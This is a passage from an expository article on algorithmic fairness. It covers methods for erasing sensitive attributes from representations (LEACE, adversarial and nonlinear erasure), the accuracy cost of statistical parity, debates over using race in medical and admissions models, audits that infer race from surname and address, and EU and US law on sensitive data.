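A developer can instead train a model to produce a representation that hides the attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, trace this approach back at least to 2013, when Richard Zemel, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published a method called learned fair representations. It replaces each person's record with a list of probabilities of belonging to a few "prototypes", which are artificial typical people. Training chooses the prototypes to minimise

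*A_z L_z* + *A_x L_x* + *A_y L_y*.

Here *L_z* is the difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype, *L_x* is the error in reconstructing the original records, and *L_y* is the error in predicting the outcome. The developer chooses the weights *A_z*, *A_x* and *A_y*. Each person's prediction is a weighted sum of their probabilities, so when *L_z* is zero, both groups receive the same average prediction.

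However, equal averages do not hide a person's group. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every member of group A has a 50 percent probability of belonging to the first. In group B, half the members have a probability of 10 percent and the other half have a probability of 90 percent. The average is 50 percent in both groups, but anyone who sees a person's probability can tell which group that person is in.

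### Training against an adversary

Later methods try to catch such patterns with an adversary, a second network that predicts the attribute from the representation. Training repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the adversary to predict the attribute more accurately.
2. Adjust the encoder, which is the network that produces the representation, so that it supports the main task well and makes the adversary's predictions worse.

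If adversarial training works, the adversary does no better than chance. But Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that a new classifier, trained after the encoder was finished, could still recover the attribute. One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary has to adapt to a different representation at every step, while the new classifier can learn from a fixed one.

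*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also describes adversarial removal as often incomplete and hard to train. If the adversary fails to predict the demographic attribute, a different classifier may still succeed, and the same is true when a probe fails.

### Linear erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed demographic information without an adversary. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at an attribute if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. They measured success by expected loss, for any convex loss function. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so when these averages are equal, the classifier has no overall difference between groups to use.

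Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Transform the representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread, which is called whitening.
2. Find the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and remove everyone's variation along them.
3. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, a representation *x* becomes

*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the overall average, *W* does the whitening, *W*⁺ undoes it, and *P* picks out the directions to remove. Among formulas of this linear type, LEACE changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance. Residualisation requires knowing every patient's group, whereas LEACE needs that information only while a developer is fitting the formula, which then applies to everyone.

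LEACE works best in cases like the earlier example, where *u* − *v* revealed the group and *u* + *v* revealed disease. If disease is equally common in both groups, LEACE removes *u* − *v* and keeps *u* + *v*, so the data still reveal disease but no longer reveal the group.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using representations from BERT. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The profession classifier also recognised men's and women's true professions at more similar rates, with a measure of the gap falling from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

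LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, because groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways, as in the example with two prototypes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives. They applied LEACE to face photographs processed by four image models, using 85 pairs of characteristics such as smiling and high cheekbones. One characteristic in each pair was the task and the other was the one to erase. These are the average AUCs for recognising the erased characteristic:

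| Classifier | Data used for the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New people | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The first result follows from the mathematics, so it would have been the same however much nonlinear information remained. The second is slightly above chance because averages estimated from one set of people do not exactly match the averages in another.

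### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that stopping every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute from a representation, without damaging the representation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Researchers have still made progress on ordinary language data.

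In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. They keep a limited number of directions in the representation, chosen to make men and women look as similar as possible. Keeping fewer directions usually hides gender better but loses more of the other information. Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders, each of which further reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. This measure is zero only when the two are independent.

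In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to erase gender from a representation, together with a decoder that reconstructs the original. The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the erased representation doesn't need to contain it. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any remaining dependence on gender. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the method has removed gender and kept everything else.

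All three groups tested their methods on biographies with BERT:

| | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Akbari and colleagues | about 56% | 56% to 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The figures for Akbari and colleagues' method come from tests by Simai and colleagues, and the higher figure is for a version that also used people's professions during erasure. These methods hide gender much better than LEACE does, but they reduce accuracy more. In six comparisons that Akbari and colleagues ran on gender and race, the best earlier method left the attribute predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

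Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute. The biographies violate this assumption because the share of women differs by profession. In a simulation, small violations caused only small losses. Training may also fail to reach the ideal conditions. For example, with representations from the language model LLaMA, classifiers could still predict gender with about 63 percent accuracy when accuracy for predicting profession was about 81 percent.

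Akbari and colleagues found that the accuracy lost through erasure also depends on the original model. With representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, they could hide gender and still predict profession almost as accurately. They suggest that much of the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession.

### Adjusting the output

A developer can impose statistical parity on a finished model without changing its data or representation. The developer ranks each group by score, chooses a selection rate such as 20 percent, and sets a separate threshold for each group that selects its top 20 percent. Nobody can then infer group membership from the decisions alone, but anyone with access to the representation can still recover it.

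Separate thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so the decision cannot be blind to group. Other methods avoid this requirement by penalising differences between groups' scores during training. Wang and colleagues compared augmentation with several such methods, including adversarial training, and found that none was consistently best across groups and measures of fairness.

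### The unavoidable cost when true rates differ

Zhao and Gordon proved that if an outcome occurs more often in one group than in another, any yes/no predictions that satisfy statistical parity must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least that difference. This holds whether a method changes the data, the model or its predictions. It also applies to a representation that completely hides group membership, because predictions based only on that representation must be positive at the same rate in both groups.

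Suppose 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have a disease, and a model flags the same share of each group. If it flags 20 out of 100 people in A, it must miss at least ten of the 30 who are sick. If it flags 20 out of 100 in B, at least ten of them must be healthy. Other choices move the errors from one group to the other:

| Flagged in each group | Minimum error rate in A | Minimum error rate in B | Sum |
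|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

When the model flags *p* percent of each group, the error rate is at least |30 − *p*| percent in A and |10 − *p*| percent in B. These minimums add up to 20 points when *p* is between 10 and 30, and to more otherwise, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10 percent or more. If the model only approximately satisfies parity, the minimum sum falls by the gap between the two flagging rates. A 5-point gap, for example, would lower it to 15 points.

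Overall accuracy can stay high despite this problem when one group is small. If group A makes up 5 percent of the population and the model flags 10 percent of each group, the overall error rate could be 1 percent even though the model would miss two-thirds of the sick people in A.

The limit matters most for accurate models. A model that is wrong about 15 percent of people in each group has error rates that sum to 30 points, so the theorem does not require any further errors. The theorem also counts a prediction as an error whenever it differs from the recorded outcome. If doctors have overlooked disease more often in group B, part of the 20-point difference comes from missed diagnoses, and some predictions counted as errors would be correct.

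*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, a 2019 paper that restates the theorem, considers accuracy parity as an alternative. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates in both groups, so a perfect model satisfies it even when the outcome's true rate differs between them.

Linear erasure can similarly reduce a model's performance, as He and colleagues showed with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. To make the averages of these two groups equal, LEACE had to remove much of the linear signal for the disease. The AUC of a linear classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

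He and colleagues therefore designed a version that makes the averages equal only among patients with the same diagnosis, so the representation can still contain whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes. With this version, the AUC for collapsed lung was 0.865, and among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes were about as hard to recognise as after ordinary LEACE.

### How to test a claim of removal

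Anyone testing a removal method should fit the method on one group of people, then train new classifiers on a second group and score them on a third, which is how He and colleagues divided their data. The classifiers should be of several kinds, including nonlinear ones, and the best score among them is the result that counts. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among several nonlinear classifiers for this reason. As with other fairness results, what a test finds at one hospital may not hold at another.

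A test should also compare people who have the same outcome. In the chest-tube study, even after LEACE, a classifier could distinguish patients with tubes from those without among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. A hospital might miss this if it compared only the overall AUCs, because the diagnosis alone predicted tubes better (0.886) than the best classifier that saw only the representation (0.804).

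This comparison can also show that a removal method has made an attribute easier to detect. He and colleagues tested a form of residualisation that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUC for recognising tubes by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original representation. Much of the subtracted difference came from the disease, so the method shifted patients with tubes away from others who had the same diagnosis.

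The last check is for what other information the method destroyed. When the purpose of the data is known, researchers can measure accuracy on the intended task separately for each group. Otherwise, they need more general measures. For example, after removing gender from a set of word representations, Saillenfest and Lemberger checked whether words that people consider similar were still close together. The correlation between closeness and human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with their method, and to 0.57 and 0.58 with two earlier ones.

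## Is it better to use a sensitive attribute or to leave it out?

Nobody can check whether a model still reflects a sensitive attribute without data on that attribute, so the useful question is at what stage to use it. A lender could use each applicant's sex in the formula that decides on the loan, use it only while training the formula, or keep it out of both and record it only to check later how men and women fared. People who object to "using race" usually mean using it in individual decisions, while many who defend it are thinking of audits, so the two sides may not disagree.

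### Training with the attribute, then hiding it

Some of the methods described earlier use each person's group, such as sex, only during training, when they penalise differences between the groups' scores. They aim for equal results from a finished model that doesn't use sex in any decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this rarely works as intended. If the other data fully reveal sex, a flexible model can reconstruct it and treat men and women differently, as if sex were an input. If the data reveal sex only partly, the model rewards traits typical of women, including in men.

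They illustrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women five, the women had longer hair, and the employer had hired based on experience alone. An ordinary model trained on those decisions was 96 percent accurate and hired women at 26 percent of the men's rate. A published method for equalising the rates raised that figure to 105 percent by favouring long hair, but accuracy fell to 74 percent. Some long-haired men with little experience got jobs, while several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience missed out on jobs they would otherwise have got.

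Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed share selected from each group, the most accurate rule selects the people in that group with the highest predicted chances of success. Suppose an employer will hire two of four women, whose chances of doing the job well are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Hiring the top two gives 1.6 good hires on average. A rule that uses hair length instead of sex might select the women with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, which gives 1.2. An employer that takes sex into account explicitly can set a separate threshold for women and still hire those with the highest chances.

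The damage was milder on real records. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science and changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to imitate past bias. The other data predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The equalising method turned 43 admissions into rejections in the half of the applications kept for testing, and five of those students were women. It could not raise the women's admission rate above 77.6 percent of the men's. Separate thresholds brought the rates almost level, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

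Training-only methods still have practical advantages. Applicants don't have to state their sex, and the decision-maker can show an inspector a list of inputs that doesn't include it. The criticism applies only to methods that make the groups' results more similar. In the hiring example, Pope and Sydnor's method, which removes only proxy effects, would give hair length a weight of about zero, but it would leave the women's hiring rate low because differences in experience would still count.

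### Group membership as an input

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that giving race or sex to an algorithm can make its predictions both more accurate and fairer. In one of their examples, a firm predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest score. Without data on sex, the algorithm has to treat everyone's ratings the same way, so it underestimates the women. If the data includes sex, it will learn to ignore the women's ratings.

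In 2018 they tested the idea on a national survey of American students, using 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They predicted from high-school records who would finish with a grade average below 2.75, and simulated a college that admitted half of the pool. The college ranked Black and White applicants in separate lists and chose how far to go down each. These are the shares of Black students it could admit while 14 percent of its class ended up below 2.75:

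| Prediction model | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race left out | 7% |
| High-school records adjusted to have equal averages by race | 11% |
| Race included | 19% |

The college used separate lists in all three cases, so the improvement comes from better predictions. The model without race ranked many Black students in the wrong order because high-school results related to college grades differently for Black and White students. It ranked some Black students among the most likely to get low grades, while the model with race ranked the same students among the least likely.

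The 19 percent figure is a limited guide to actual admissions. Black students made up about 10 percent of the sample, so a class of half the pool that was 19 percent Black would include nearly all of them (about 96 percent, if every student counted equally), and few colleges would consider such a policy. The simulation also lacked SAT scores, and 469 students is a small group for estimating a separate pattern. The effect would also vary by college. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) estimated from data for 2012 to 2020 that racial preferences mattered less at less selective colleges.

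Including the attribute can also hurt the disadvantaged group. If a firm's records show that women managers tend to leave sooner than men, a model that uses sex to predict length of service will lower its prediction for every woman, including those who would have stayed for decades. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that this would be unlawful discrimination, however accurate the prediction.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, modelled mathematically when to allow sensitive attributes as inputs. In their model, a public-spirited decision-maker always trains on everything that predicts the outcome, including group membership, and then pursues fairness by changing the cut-offs. This holds even if the training data are biased, as long as they contain some signal. Changing a group's cut-off can correct an error that affects the whole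 group equally, but it cannot correct the ranking within the group if, for example, managers underrate some women and not others.

For private firms, some of which want to discriminate, the answer depends on what they must disclose. When a regulator cannot see how a firm decides, Rambachan and colleagues find that limits on inputs make sense, because a firm that wants to discriminate can use extra information to screen people out. When firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can allow any input that predicts the outcome and catch firms that depart from the prediction. The result assumes that the groups do not differ in average productivity once the observed characteristics are known, and that the regulator can carry out such audits, which most agencies would find difficult.

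### The case against race correction in medicine

For decades, doctors have used formulas that adjust results for the patient's race. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) collected examples from heart medicine, obstetrics, cancer care and other fields, and warned that many of them could direct care away from minority patients. For example, an American Heart Association score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure added three points if the patient was not Black, and the association gave no reason for the adjustment. This made Black patients appear to be at lower risk, and doctors were supposed to use the score when allocating care.

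The best-known example is the estimate of kidney function. Muscles release a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so doctors use the amount left in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys filter. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) traces the race factor to an equation from 2000, whose developers had found more creatinine in Black participants than in White ones with the same kidney function. That equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210, and a later one by 1.159. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The smaller factor raises a result of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient with that result would have had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

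US transplant centres have since had to recalculate Black candidates' waiting times without the factor. At the hospital described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), 109 of 274 eligible Black candidates gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 gained none because the necessary laboratory records were missing.

Removing the race factor can also harm patients. Doctors reduce the dose of some cancer drugs, or withhold them, when the kidneys filter poorly. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a study of 340 Black patients by Casal and colleagues, who calculated how removing the factor would affect eligibility and dosing for ten such drugs. Depending on the drug, the number of patients who would have been ineligible or needed an adjusted dose rose by 61 to 163 percent. Removing the factor, which gets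 some patients onto the transplant list earlier, may therefore leave others with too little chemotherapy. Better measurement can ease this conflict. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) describes newer equations that leave out race and can use another blood marker, cystatin C, either instead of creatinine or together with it.

Lung tests raise a similar problem. Software has commonly set the normal lung capacity for Black patients 10 to 15 percent lower than for White patients of the same age, sex and height. If a Black patient breathes out 3.1 litres and the standard for White patients is 4.0 litres, the result is 78 percent of normal, below the 80 percent that many doctors have treated as the cutoff. Against a race-corrected standard of 3.5 litres, the same breath is 89 percent of normal. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of the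 people used to set the lower standard, the correction makes that damage look normal. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a race-neutral standard would change whether about 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. The two standards predicted later lung disease about equally well, so the correction did not make the test more informative.

### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

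Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California after bowel cancer surgery. The researchers predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, with and without race as an input. A predicted risk of 5 percent or more counted as a warning, which might lead to closer monitoring.

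| | Recurrences missed, race left out | Recurrences missed, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Cancer returned in 9.5 percent of White patients and in 12.5 to 13.8 percent of patients in the other groups. Including race therefore raised the minority patients' scores, and the model missed fewer of their recurrences. Including race also brought Black patients' predicted risks closer to their actual risks.

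But including race did not make the model better at finding recurrences overall. It missed 7.2 percent of them without race and 7.3 percent with it, and the AUC was 0.75 either way. Judging by the recurrence rates, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. The gap between groups in false alarms tripled, from 5.6 to 17.8 points. On a measure that weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up, including race helped Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly hurt Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone scored higher on that measure than using either model. The groups were small and the uncertainty was wide, so these results support including race less strongly than Khor and colleagues suggest in their conclusion.

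The reason to include race is clearer when the records are faulty. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them recruited at community health centres. White participants who reported a family history of bowel cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years, compared with White participants who did not. For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history did not help predict the disease. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. For some of them, "no known history" probably meant that nobody had told them their family history or asked about it.

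An algorithm without race counts a blank family history as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. Zink and colleagues compared it with one that included race and let the weight of family history vary by race. Black participants made up 69 percent of the sample, 66.1 percent of the highest-risk half under the algorithm without race, and 74.4 percent of that half under the algorithm with race. Including race therefore changed who would be offered screening, although the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

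The largest of these studies, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used records of 931,186 women to test the effect of removing race from a model that helps women decide how often to have a mammogram. Among women screened every year, the version without race predicted 61 percent of the number of advanced cancers that Black women developed and 128 percent of the number that Asian women developed. The version with race matched the totals in every group, but a regression with a term for each group does that almost automatically on the data used to fit it.

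Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model rated 75.3 percent at intermediate or high risk, while the version without race rated only 47.5 percent that way. For Asian women, removing race raised the share from 6.1 to 16.7 percent. Including race also means more unnecessary tests for Black women, since it puts 58.5 percent of all Black women in the higher-risk categories, compared with 24.1 percent without it.

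### What separates the kidney from the cancer models

Clinics can measure kidney and lung function, and race was a crude way to adjust an imperfect measurement. A second blood marker can do this better. But nobody can measure today whether a cancer will appear in ten years, and the records that might replace race, such as family history, are worse for Black patients. Khor and colleagues accept that developers of other medical models have replaced race with clinical variables without losing accuracy for any group. Where that is possible, there is little reason to use race as an input.

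A higher score also leads to different care in these cases. The kidney factor made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, while race in the breast cancer model makes Black women eligible for more screening. Vyas and colleagues argue that when the cause of a racial difference is uncertain, doctors should prefer practices that may reduce inequities. That principle counts against the kidney factor and in favour of keeping race in the breast cancer model, though some Asian women would then miss out on extra screening.

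A prediction can also be accurate about the past but a poor guide to treatment. One calculator lowered the estimated chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean for Black and Hispanic women. Vyas and colleagues point out that marital status and insurance type also predicted success in the underlying study, but the developers used race and left those out. Neither marriage nor insurance affects labour directly, so the difference in success rates probably came partly from women's circumstances and care. A doctor who advises against vaginal birth because of the score may help maintain that difference.

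### Hiding information from recruiters

Some governments have considered hiding applicants' names from recruiters, as California hides suspects' names from prosecutors. France passed a law in 2006 requiring larger firms to use anonymous résumés but never put it into effect. The economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon ran a trial with the public employment service in 2010 and 2011. For randomly chosen vacancies, the service removed the top of each résumé, which gave the applicant's name, address, age, sex and family status. Employers received ordinary résumés for the other vacancies.

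Anonymous résumés reduced the chance of an interview for the people they were meant to protect. Candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods had about a one in ten chance of an interview with an ordinary résumé and about one in 22 with an anonymous one. For other candidates, the chance rose from about one in eight to one in six.

Firms could choose whether to take part, and about four in ten declined. Those that agreed were probably friendlier to minority candidates than average, and anonymity stopped them from acting on that preference. Behaghel and colleagues also suggest that a recruiter who knows a candidate's background may be more forgiving of a gap in employment or weak French. The trial shows that a voluntary scheme can hurt the candidates it is meant to help. A compulsory scheme would also cover firms that discriminate, and might help candidates there. Olof Åslund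 and Oskar Nordström Skans found that anonymous applications in Gothenburg, Sweden, raised the interview chances of women and people of non-Western origin, although that comparison was not randomised.

Hiding one fact can also make decision-makers rely more on another. Many American states and cities have banned questions about criminal records on job applications, partly to help Black applicants. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such bans. Among employers that had to drop the question, White applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43 percent more after it. This suggests that employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess who had one.

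### Auditing without the attribute

US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages, where they must. Auditors of other loans therefore estimate race from surname and address, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It takes the racial make-up of people with a given surname from the census and updates it with the place where the person lives:

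P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose that 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White, ignoring other groups. Suppose also that one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 40,000 White Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood rate gives 0.4/10,000 = 0.00004 for Black and 0.6/40,000 = 0.000015 for White. The first is 73 percent of their total, so the applicant has a 73 percent chance of being Black. If the two neighbourhood rates were swapped, the chance would be 14 percent. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

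An auditor can then assign each applicant to their most likely group, or count this applicant as 73 percent Black and 27 percent White. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed the errors of both approaches in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Two invented lenders show how the errors arise. Each has 100 applicants from a neighbourhood that is 80 percent Black and 100 from one that is 80 percent White, and the auditor knows only where applicants live. One lender approves 50 percent of applicants from the mostly Black neighbourhood and 70 percent from the mostly White one, whatever their race. The other approves 50 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of White applicants, wherever they live.

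| | True gap between Black and White applicants | Estimate from likeliest group | Estimate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that favours a neighbourhood | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Lender that favours White applicants | 10 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |

Assigning each person to their likeliest group exaggerates the gap at the first lender, because it treats neighbourhoods as if they were races. Using probabilities gives the right answer there but misses almost two-thirds of the gap at the second lender, where neighbours of different races get different treatment. In general, the probability method goes wrong when race affects the outcome among people with the same surname and address, and auditors often want to find out whether it does.

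Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested this on public mortgage data that records applicants' race, using only location to infer it. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group generally overestimated the disparity between groups, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off for assignment. Using each applicant's probabilities of belonging to the groups tended to underestimate it. A lender and a regulator could therefore each choose a defensible method that suits their side.

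Asking people directly avoids these errors and, if only the auditors see the answers, does not affect anyone's application. But a company that holds data on race can misuse or leak it, and some applicants will refuse to answer because they fear this. Separate storage and strict access rules reduce this risk. Estimating race from surnames instead does not remove the risk, since anyone with the customer list can make the same estimate.

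### What the law allows

European data-protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

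In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move this exception into a new Article 4a and extend it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. This would let more companies look for bias, but it would also spread sensitive data more widely, which the Act's strict conditions are meant to prevent. Neither version permits a company to use ethnic origin in the decisions themselves.

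US law is strictest about using sensitive attributes in individual decisions. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, colleges may not use an applicant's race in admissions, so they could not adopt the policy that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act explicitly forbids employers from setting different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which is the remedy that Lipton and colleagues favour. The law leaves more room at the design stage, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that some race-conscious choices in building a model do not count as discrimination. Lenders may also collect otherwise forbidden information for a "self-test" of their compliance with the credit rules.

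Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But companies have less reason to audit for unequal results when no agency will ask about them, and some may fear that private plaintiffs would use an audit as evidence.

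Federal agencies are still concerned about proxies. The Bureau's proposal kept the ban on lenders adopting neutral-looking criteria as proxies to favour or disfavour a group, which would still cover deliberate redlining. In July 2025 the Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds against "unlawful proxy discrimination", such as asking applicants about "lived experience" or recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. Those examples involve proxies that help minorities, whereas Dwork and colleagues worried about proxies that harm them.

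The courts have not settled whether an institution may deliberately use race-neutral means to increase diversity. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* points out that Supreme Court doctrine is inconsistent on this question. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's admissions policy that reserved places for top students from every local middle school, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.
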